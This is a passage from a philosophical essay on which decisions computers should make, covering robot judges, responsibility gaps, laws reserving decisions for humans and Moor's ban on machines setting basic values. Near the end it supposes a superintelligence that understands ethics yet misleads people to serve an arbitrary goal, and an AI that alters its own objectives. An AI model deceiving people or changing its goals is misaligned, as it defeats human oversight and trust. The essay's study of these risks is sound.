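Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, because they give up responsibility for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may start to ask whether the law is just. If a program applied the same law, however correctly, nobody would be in that position. Legislators could learn from published figures how many people the law had sent to prison, but the figures would probably prompt fewer doubts than a defendant in the room.

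Part of her argument is weak. She objects that AI systems judge people as members of groups, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But a doctor who picks a drug because it cured 80% of similar patients is also reasoning from a group, and a patient would be foolish to object. People can fairly demand the chance to point out facts that set them apart, and a program can give them that chance, at least in part.

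A harder problem arises when the machine decides better than people do. Suppose that judges wrongly imprison 30 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly imprison 20. Keeping the judges gives all 1,000 defendants a human being who bears the weight of the decision, but ten more of them are wrongly imprisoned. It would be hard to persuade those ten that the arrangement protected their dignity. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, as someone might after biased treatment by human ones. But if defendants can waive the protection, they have a right to choose who decides, rather than the prohibition Weizenbaum wanted.

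A court might also let a program work out the answer and have a judge take responsibility for it. The judge could hear the defendant, study the program's proposal and adopt it as their own, ready to defend it. Susienka doubts that this would last, and cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in such posts become "moral crumple zones", whose main function is to absorb blame. Her doubt is reasonable where judges have no time to disagree with the program. But judges that busy have little time for defendants either, so her argument counts against crowded courts as well as computers. A bail hearing before a human judge may last only a few minutes.

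### A judge who could be the defendant

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, gave a more political argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They think that in a democracy the people who judge should be open to judgment themselves, and they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a driver of causing a death usually drives too, and may one day be the defendant. This may make the juror more careful, but even if it doesn't, citizens who could swap places are governing one another as equals.

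John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, relies on a similar ideal in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where a patient may care only whether the diagnosis is right and little about whether a person or a machine made it. He thinks a robot judge would sacrifice the reciprocity among fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law, even if its sentences were less biased. According to the 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the computer scientist Henry Thompson argued that a computer should not judge us unless it could recognize that it shared in our humanity, since otherwise it would lack compassion. A machine might in theory meet this condition.

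An experiment in which language models applied precedent more consistently than federal judges would not change any of their minds. The better reply is that courts already do without role reversal. No adult who judges a child in a juvenile court can be a defendant there, and a rich judge will not be prosecuted for sleeping in a doorway. A defender of role reversal can say that the law applies to the judge in principle, and that this formal equality is what matters. But then a program could come close to satisfying the requirement. The legislators who adopted the program and the officials who ran it would be subject to its decisions like everyone else, so citizens would still live under a procedure they had chosen for themselves. The argument for role reversal works best for juries, which let ordinary people take part directly in deciding whom to condemn.

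Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She names the American legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate of such a right, but his article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is mostly sceptical of it. Huq considers four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individualised, and harm to others. He finds that none justifies a general right.

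Some of these grounds fail. Accuracy is a reason to use the machine whenever its record is better. A chance to be heard matters a great deal, but a program can consider the evidence a person submits, and a human official can ignore it. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and would address worries about due process, privacy and discrimination. This right would protect a defendant from a badly built program, but it would not help a defendant who objects to being judged by any program at all.

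### Who answers for the outcome

In 1979, the year of Moor's paper, an IBM presentation included a slide with the words "a computer can never be held accountable" and the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Trystan Goetze, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, describes the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA. Moor agreed that computers can't be held accountable, but he concluded instead that people must keep asking his questions about competence and values. His inference is better because people can be held accountable for a computer's decisions, just as a guard dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone.

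Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. *Computers in control* (Kuflik, 1999) distinguishes six. One of its cases is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. In a Texas hospital, an operator corrected a mistyped command, and the machine delivered far more radiation than intended. A technician then told the patient, who was crying out in pain, that the machine could not have burned him.

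| Kind of responsibility | What it means | In the Therac-25 case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Bringing about an outcome | The machine burned the patient |
| Functional role | Performing a function within a system | The software controlled the dose |
| Moral accountability | Being able to give reasons, admit fault and make amends | The manufacturer's and the hospital's staff could do this |
| Honorific | Taking proper care over one's effect on others | A careful technician would have taken the patient's cries seriously |
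| Role | Having duties that go with a position | The technician had a duty to treat the patient safely |
| Oversight | Reviewing performance and stepping in when necessary | Staff could have shut the machine down |

A computer can be responsible in the causal and functional senses. Arthur Kuflik, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, doesn't rule out a morally accountable machine, and thinks rejecting one because of what it is made of would be akin to racism. His main argument is about today's kind of computer. He thinks careful people can give it a job but can never give up oversight entirely. They may sometimes have to give up the power to override single decisions, but they must still review the arrangement from time to time and be ready to end it. We treat human experts the same way. A sensible patient follows a good doctor's advice but finds another doctor if the first turns up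 drunk. Kuflik believes that Moor's "continuing responsibility" amounts to the same requirement, and he seems to be right.

It is harder to blame the people who oversee a system when the system learns. Moor pointed out to Kuflik that a program can evolve beyond what its programmers wrote, so their decisions may have little to do with what it later does. Kuflik replied that the people who programmed it to evolve are still ultimately responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that holding people responsible becomes less reasonable as they lose control over how such systems behave. He called the result a responsibility gap, according to the 2020 version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

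Goetze sets out the reasoning. On the usual view, you are responsible for something only if you controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what you were doing. Suppose a bank's program learns from past loans and rejects an applicant for a bad reason that nobody had foreseen. Its developers didn't know it would use that reason, and the bank's staff didn't make the decision. Dozens of people may also have each contributed a little. Greater competence doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because rarer errors are harder to foresee.

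The gap in responsibility is narrower than it looks, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how things will go wrong. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for the danger to visitors, even without being able to predict which one it will bite. Similarly, a bank that installs a program it can't explain has chosen to risk its applicants' money and prospects, knowing that some of them will suffer from errors it can't predict.

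The law can also hold someone liable without proof of fault. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that software developers should be strictly liable for their products, as makers of hazardous materials can be. Sometimes existing law is enough to hold a company responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

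Goetze thinks that liability is only a partial solution, and that developers and users should also take responsibility as parents do for a child's bad behaviour. Parents may not be to blame for a broken window, but we expect them to apologize, explain and put things right. People who build or run a decision system should do the same, and if they can't explain its decisions, they should replace it. That requirement would rule out many systems with excellent records, so on Moor's view it would need a defence in each case. It seems reasonable to require an explanation for a rejected loan, but much less reasonable to withdraw a program that reliably detects cancers because nobody can explain how it does so.

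Victims may need more than compensation and apologies. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, argues that they need to be able to tell a wrongdoer "you have wronged me", and that it makes no more sense to say this to a computer than to a heart attack. Alrawashdeh would therefore reserve "original" decisions, such as making rules, for moral agents, and let computers make "derivative" ones, which apply the rules. If a nurse correctly follows a hospital's guidelines and a patient has a heart attack in the queue, any blame belongs to whoever wrote bad guidelines, and that person would be just as answerable if a computer had taken the nurse's place.

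She counts judges' decisions as derivative, so her line would allow computers in the courtroom, where Weizenbaum least wanted them. She admits that the line is blurry, and it is blurriest in judging, because courts partly make the rules they apply, as when they decide what counts as "reasonable care". The need for someone to blame must also be weighed against the need for fewer victims. If a program cut deadly mistakes from ten a year to two, few people would go back to ten so that each bereaved family had someone to blame.

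### Tasks that lose their point

Kuflik describes another group of tasks that people should keep doing themselves even when a computer would do them better. He imagines a system called Gift-Perfect, which knows all about your friends and family. You type "birthday gift for Mom", and it works out what would please her, orders it and pays from your account. It might choose better than you would, but a gift is also supposed to show that you thought about her, and a gift chosen this way doesn't. Similarly, having a computer finish your crossword spoils it, even if the computer is fast and gets every answer right.

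Results still count. In O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", a husband and wife each give up a treasured possession to buy the other a present, and each present is useless without the possession its recipient gave up. Kuflik notes that the story would lose most of its pathos if only the effort mattered. He claims that in some activities the right person has to produce the result.

In February 2023, after a mass shooting at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students a message about looking after one another, with a note at the end that ChatGPT had helped write it. Students were offended, and the office apologized. Using ChatGPT for this message was wrong even if there was no fault in the wording.

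Kuflik takes such cases to count against judging actions only by their results. Moor could answer that his view already covers them, because a mother's disappointment on learning how her son chose the gift is one of the results. The two would disagree about a mother who never finds out. Most people would probably say that something has still gone wrong. If so, it matters who makes the choice, apart from any effect on how she feels. Moor could count thoughtfulness itself among our basic values, but no computer, however competent, could promote that value by doing the task for us.

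Weizenbaum's argument would be stronger if judging belonged to this group. A criminal sentence sets a number of years and also expresses the community's condemnation, and people may reasonably think that only a member of the community can express that. This is a good reason for a human to pronounce the sentence in a murder trial, and some reason for a human to choose it. It barely applies to a parking fine, and it doesn't apply to calculating a release date.

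### What people have reserved for themselves

In January 1978, before Moor published his paper, France barred courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. A similar rule remains in force, and it applies however accurate the profile is. Its most natural justification is Weizenbaum's objection that a court shouldn't reduce a whole person to a profile.

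Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers far more decisions but is easier to avoid. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a lender's refusal of credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

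When the European Commission proposed a forerunner of Article 22 in the early 1990s, it said it feared that officials would give too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result and so abdicate their own responsibilities. Moor and Weizenbaum shared that fear. Article 22 lets people consent to an automated decision, so it fits a concern for responsibility and fair treatment better than the view that dignity always requires a human decision.

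A lender could try to get around the word "solely" by paying somebody to approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Britain, by contrast, loosened its rules with a 2025 law that allows most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they use sensitive information such as health data.

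Rules for courts are stricter. Italy's AI law of September 2025 reserves for judges all decisions about interpreting and applying the law and assessing evidence. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help judges apply the law to facts as high-risk. Its statement that humans must make the final decisions is in the preamble, which creates no duty by itself. The Act's duties for these systems will apply only from December 2027, after a postponement described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

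In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court instructed the country's courts that AI must never replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes, and that responsibility stays with the judge. The instruction is not a statute. It directly contradicts Moor's approach, because it rules out AI replacing judges regardless of any evidence of competence.

The US and China have so far made only non-binding statements about human control of military decisions. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). "Involved" could also describe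 either an officer who chooses a target or one who has ten seconds to approve the computer's choice. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed something narrower and clearer, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that statement, but it wasn't a treaty.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026) reports that he also warned against giving AI systems legal personhood, because it could obscure human responsibility. His statement does not bind governments. He also asked for less than Weizenbaum did, because a court could let a computer choose sentences and still meet a demand for oversight, as long as people checked its work and could stop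 using it.

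## Whether computers may decide our basic values

Moor thinks computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which of them should take priority. His examples of basic values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth and understanding. Decisions about basic goals and values are the only kind he would permanently reserve for people, whereas laws that reserve judging for people keep many everyday decisions away from computers.

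### Two reasons for the ban

Moor's argument is short, and it leaves step 4 unstated:

1. Basic values are the ultimate norms by which we judge actions and decisions.
2. By definition, we have no further values by which to judge the basic ones.
3. We want computers to work for our ends.
4. A computer with the power to decide our basic values could give us different ends.
5. So computers should never have that power.

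He gives two examples of what might go wrong. A computer might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare, or treat inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning.

The argument combines objections about testing and power. If there are no higher values by which to judge our basic ones, nobody could test whether a computer had chosen them well. Even if a test showed that the computer was good at choosing them, we might not want it to do so, because we want our own ends served.

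The objection about testing applies to people as well as computers, since nobody has tested whether parliaments or philosophers choose basic values well, and by step 2 nobody could. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Moor's reply to Weizenbaum, in which he imagined a computer justifying its legal decisions with a superb theory of justice. A theory of justice is largely an account of which values should take priority, so Moor must think that people could recognize a computer's good reasoning about values.

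The objection about power is stronger, because it doesn't assume that the computer would choose badly. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons similarly about machines, arguing that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. In the same way, a mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her happy but indifferent to them. Almost any replacement for our current values looks worse when we judge it by those values.

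But this reasoning protects bad values as well as good ones. A slaveholder who judged abolition by their own values would also have refused to change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether people a few years from now will see us as barbarians, perhaps for keeping chimpanzees in cages. Bostrom says that his argument need not apply to human beings, who have competing drives and may not have a top goal at all. Someone who values both tradition and kindness, for example, can use one to criticize the other.

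Moor could answer that abolition did not change a basic value, because people already thought suffering was bad and abolitionists made them apply this to everyone. But that answer makes his ban much narrower. If deciding whose suffering counts only applies a basic value, the ban would let a computer decide how much chickens' suffering should count, and so whether most chicken farming should end. If it is instead a decision about basic values, then those values have changed a great deal, often for the better, and the ban might keep us from correcting a mistake.

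The ban covers deciding but not advising, so the risk is smaller than it sounds. A computer may argue that we treat chickens badly, as long as people keep the power to accept or reject it.

### A priority inside a transplant formula

Moor thinks the ban would exclude very little, since our basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. This is plausible for the values themselves, because few people want less happiness or more suffering. But he also forbids computers to decide the priorities among basic values, and people often disagree about those.

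Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who could use it. Anna is 35, would gain 15 years of life from the transplant, and has waited one year. Ben is 60, would gain six years, and has waited six. A program gives each patient a score:

score = w × years gained + (1 − w) × years waited

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. Anna scores 15w + (1 − w), which is 1 + 14w. Ben scores 6w + 6(1 − w), which is 6 whatever the weight. Anna gets the kidney if 1 + 14w is more than 6, which happens when w is above about 0.36.

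Medical evidence can show how long Anna would live with a new kidney, but not what w should be. A high w gives priority to saving as much life as possible, and a low w to fairness between people who have queued. A doctor who sees only the final ranking will probably take it for a medical finding.

The priority can be harder to spot than a weight in a formula. Britain's scheme for offering livers, introduced in 2018, scores many patients by how much longer they would probably live with a transplant than without one, but it counts only the next five years. A technical reason for the limit is that predictions become less reliable further ahead. But the limit also means that a 30-year-old who would gain 40 years gets credit for at most five, as does a 65-year-old who would gain 15. The choice of limit therefore affects how the scheme treats young and old.

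Moor's best example of a decision to hand over has the same feature. He would let computers drive, and would even stop people from overriding them if that saved enough lives. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains that the planning software in a self-driving car usually adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the lane and saving energy, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the numbers express a defensible ethical judgment. Yet a car that passes a cyclist a little faster saves its passenger time but puts the cyclist at slightly more risk.

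### Whether anyone could keep to the ban

Deborah Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that the ban on computers deciding our basic values is impossible to keep, because values are by their nature bound up with the decisions that computers make.

The kidney formula partly supports her by showing that a computer can't rank the patients without some priority between years gained and years waited. But Moor could say that the ban still holds, because a person chose w and the computer only applied it.

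This answer fails when nobody chose the weight. Suppose the hospital instead trains a program on thousands of past cases to pick the patient its surgeons would have picked. The program will trade years gained against years waited at some rate, but no surgeon or engineer set that rate, and the surgeons may never have agreed on one. Samuel's checkers program also learned its own weights in the 1950s, but those weights only affected the outcome of a board game.

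Language models weigh values in even more kinds of cases. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as quoted by the Prindle Institute, generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", and does not define good values as a fixed set of "correct" ones. If someone asks such a model whether their frail father should move into a nursing home, it has to weigh his safety against his independence, and no employee decided in advance how much each should count for him. There is good reason for this, since rigid rules would handle many families badly. But the model's answer then sets the priority between safety and independence, even though the family still makes the decision.

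So Johnson is right about the ban if it means that no computer may ever settle a priority among values. People could keep a weaker version that requires them to find out what priorities a program applies and to be able to change them. In the kidney case, testers could repeatedly show the trained program Anna and Ben, increasing Ben's waiting time until the program switches to him. If it switches when Ben has waited ten years, he has waited nine years longer than Anna and would gain nine years less, so the program is treating a year waited as equal to a year gained. A committee could decide whether it agrees. A real program would use many more facts and might not trade them off at a constant rate, so the testers would need many such comparisons.

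Wang gives an example of people keeping this choice for themselves. Researchers led by Dimitris Bertsimas simulated hundreds of possible rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. For each rule, the researchers recorded how many people would die, how much access would vary between regions and how far the livers would travel. They could then discard any rule that another rule matched or beat on all three measures. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

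### Deferring to a better reasoner

Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent computer should have more say over values than Moor allows. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions more accurately than people, as far as those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on an idea from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

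Bostrom's condition about correct answers matters here. A better reasoner is more likely to find the right priority between years gained and years waited, if there is one. But if the priority depends partly on what we care about, the computer may have nothing to discover until we decide what we care about.

Even where a moral question has a correct answer, a machine that knows it may not report it honestly. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine might understand ethics perfectly and still tell us whatever would get it more paperclips. Suppose people answer 70% of moral questions correctly and a superintelligence could answer 95% correctly. If there is a 30% chance that its goal would lead it to mislead us every time, deferring to it would give us right answers only 66.5% of the time (the 70% chance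 that it is honest times 95%), which is worse than relying on people. We therefore need evidence about a machine's motives as well as its competence before we defer to it.

Bostrom doesn't want to leave everything to a machine. He thinks its designers must choose its first goal with great care, and he recommends friendliness towards human beings and probably many other sentient creatures. He argues that a machine with a clear, friendly top goal would keep it, just as a true friend doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you.

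The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, doubts that a machine would always keep its goal. The argument that it would assumes that the machine can predict perfectly what its actions will do to it, but a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. A machine with an imperfect model might change its own goal by accident. It might even do so deliberately, if it chose actions by some rule other than the highest expected score. Dennis also distinguishes values that people impose on a machine from values that it works out for itself, which we cannot be certain of shaping. This makes Moor's fear of a computer changing the ultimate norms more realistic, because it could happen without anybody giving the computer that job.

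### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes using a machine's intelligence without letting it impose its own values. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's "decision", which is what he asks for, from his "volition", which is what he would ask for if he knew better.

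Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act only where those wishes agree strongly enough. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

The machine's prediction becomes less trustworthy as it moves further from what people want now. Fred would agree about the box as soon as he looked inside. He might need years of education to accept some other conclusions, and might never understand the rest. Yudkowsky would therefore require much more certainty for "do this" than for "stop". If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it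 should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If it can't predict what people would want, it should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

This seems to respect Moor's ban, since the machine would discover our values rather than choose them. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and he criticizes plans to give machines a few fixed moral principles because such plans leave no way to recover if the principles are wrong. But somebody must first decide what counts as knowing more or growing up together, and which people to include. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers would choose this starting point and that different starting points might lead to different results. Johnson's objection applies here too, because the method for discovering our values already has values built into it.

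Yudkowsky is also much more cautious about people who claim to know what others really want. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept that, because people are poor at predicting one another's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering. He exempts the machine because it would be much better at predicting these wishes, so his case depends on showing that it would be.

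### What could show competence about values

Yudkowsky says he would trust a design only as far as he saw that it worked, which is close to Moor's demand for evidence. Some of this evidence would be easy to get. A program could predict how each of a thousand people will view assisted dying after a month of reading and discussion, and testers could compare the predictions with what those people say. Accurate predictions would show that the program can predict changes of mind over a month, but they wouldn't show that the changes were improvements.

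A harder test would be to train a program only on texts written before 1750 and ask it which accepted practices were wrong. If it condemned slavery, it would have anticipated a view that nearly everyone now shares, but it might only be repeating people who had already condemned slavery by then. There are also few such cases. Even if the program got 12 great moral changes right out of 12, its error rate could plausibly be about 22%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, and that assumes the cases are independent, which they aren't. The test also assumes that our present views are right, although we wanted a superintelligent adviser because they might not be.

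In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls described another way to assess values. We start with judgments about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise whichever we are less sure of, and we continue until our principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

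For example, a member of the hospital's committee might think that each kidney should go where it will add the most years of life. She then notices that this puts disabled patients with shorter life expectancies behind everyone else, which seems wrong to her. She can change the principle, perhaps by giving more weight to waiting time, or she can decide that her reaction was mistaken. Either way, she has assessed a basic priority without appealing to any higher value. This counts against step 2 of Moor's argument, because we can check basic values against one another and against our judgments of cases.

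Reflective equilibrium therefore gives us part of the missing standard. Testers could count how many of the committee's firm judgments a computer's proposed principle contradicts, and check whether another principle contradicts fewer. A computer could be very good at finding such conflicts, since it can work through millions of imaginary patients. But principles and judgments can fit together and still be wrong. A consistent racist could reach equilibrium, and two thoughtful people might reach different equilibria. The order in which the computer presented the cases might also affect the committee's conclusions.

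This method also leaves the last step to people. The aim is to make the committee's own judgments fit together, so the committee has to decide what to give up in each conflict. A computer could predict those decisions, but if the members disagreed with a prediction after careful thought, the prediction would be wrong.

### Choices that no score can rank

Sometimes people consider all the facts and still find neither option better. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, says that such options may be "on a par". She means that we can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Each is better in some ways, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. Her examples include choosing between being a physician and an architect, and between having children and devoting oneself to a career.

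Wang describes a standard way to tell such options apart from equal ones. Suppose you can't choose between a job as a lawyer and one as a philosopher. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to either should settle the choice. But if the law firm offered another £100 a year, you would probably still be undecided.

A program that gives each option a single score can't reproduce this. If neither job is better, their scores must be the same, say 70 each. When the pay rise lifts the law job to 71, the program has to rank it above philosophy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out that parity, unlike equality, doesn't carry over from one pair of options to the next. Philosophy is on a par with both the original law job and the better-paid one, but the better-paid one is better than the original. They expect this to make parity a considerable extra challenge for robots.

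Wang concludes that AI agents built to find the best-scoring option can't recognize hard choices. Listing every option that no other option beats on all counts doesn't solve the problem. Such a list would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because eating cake is better on one count, getting cake, but nobody finds that choice hard. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), a February interview in Cherwell, Chang said that such systems force a solution that people may not have wanted, and that fixing this would require fundamentally rewiring their architecture.

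The fault may be easier to fix than that. Wang suggests giving a program several sets of weights, each of which a reasonable person could hold, and treating a choice as hard when they favour different options. Suppose the committee thinks any w from 0.3 to 0.5 is reasonable for kidneys. Anna wins if w is above 0.36 and Ben wins if it is below, so the program should report a hard choice. If Ben had waited another six months, the dividing line would move only to about 0.38, and the choice would still be hard. If Anna stood to gain 25 years, she would win under every permitted weight. Wang hasn't tested the idea, but it shows that a computer needn't always give a single answer. People still have to decide which weights are reasonable.

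The argument also applies less clearly to language models, as Wang accepts. They predict text rather than rank options by a fixed score, and they can write that a choice is hard. Wang thinks they only play the part of a decision maker, because the seafood in Lisbon or the architecture in Barcelona means nothing to them. But if a hospital acts on a model's answer, Ben loses the kidney whether or not the choice meant anything to the model. Testers could check whether a model recognizes hard choices by slightly improving one option and seeing whether its answer changes. But this test might not distinguish a hard choice from uncertainty about which option is better, which can also persist after a small improvement.

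### Who should settle a hard choice

Chang proposes that machines should recognize hard choices and hand them to people. She told Cherwell that people can then settle them by committing to an option. Someone who commits to philosophy, for example, gives herself a new reason to be a philosopher. Chang thinks that no machine can do this for us, and she compares letting an AI system make every decision for you to letting well-meaning parents choose your career and spouse. The choices might be good, but you would become the person your parents wanted. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that fully autonomous robots can't settle hard choices by commitment.

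Wang adds that current AI agents can't reconsider their own objectives as people can. Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, could make himself care more about one than the other. An AI agent with the same ability could change its own objectives, at least within limits. Wang doubts that this would be worth the risk, and it is what Moor most wanted to prevent.

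Chang's proposal suits personal decisions best. A career shapes the life of the person who chooses it, so it makes sense for that person to commit. A committee that commits to saving as many years as possible makes Anna's life better and Ben's worse, and Ben can ask why his chances should depend on what the committee chose to stand for that day. It would be fairer for the committee to commit in advance to a rule for all patients, or to draw lots. Chang says that how the options compare in a hard choice never by itself justifies tossing a coin, but she allows outside reasons, such as saving time. Fairness between patients seems a better reason than saving time. Wang thinks a coin is suitable for small hard choices, such as where to go on holiday.

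In some jobs, computers also could not hand every hard choice to a person. Wang notes that a self-driving car may face many such choices in one journey, and that asking the passenger each time would be dangerous. People would have to set the priorities beforehand, as engineers already do when they adjust the weights. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes Chang's objection to designers repeatedly changing the weights until the results look acceptable. This practice would be easier to defend if the designers published the weights and the people on the road had some say in them.

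### Accepting a machine's moral judgment

In 2008, Blay Whitby, who works on the ethics of computing at the University of Sussex, asked instead in what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgment from a machine. He argued that people would accept one in some circumstances, and he thought this raised urgent practical problems, but he did not conclude that they should accept it. Computers can seem unprejudiced because people think of them as purely logical, but in practice they reflect the prejudices of their designers.

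Later evidence supports his prediction. For instance, members of the public have rated a language model's moral advice slightly above a philosopher's. That doesn't show the model should replace the philosopher, because people can accept a judgment for bad reasons, as some of ELIZA's users did when they credited it with understanding.

Whitby's question also reveals a gap in Moor's ban, which applies only to giving computers the power to decide. Suppose millions of people ask the same model whether to take a better job far from their ageing parents, and its answers slightly favour the job. Each person is free to ignore the advice, but if most don't, a whole society may come to put work further ahead of family without anyone deciding that it should.
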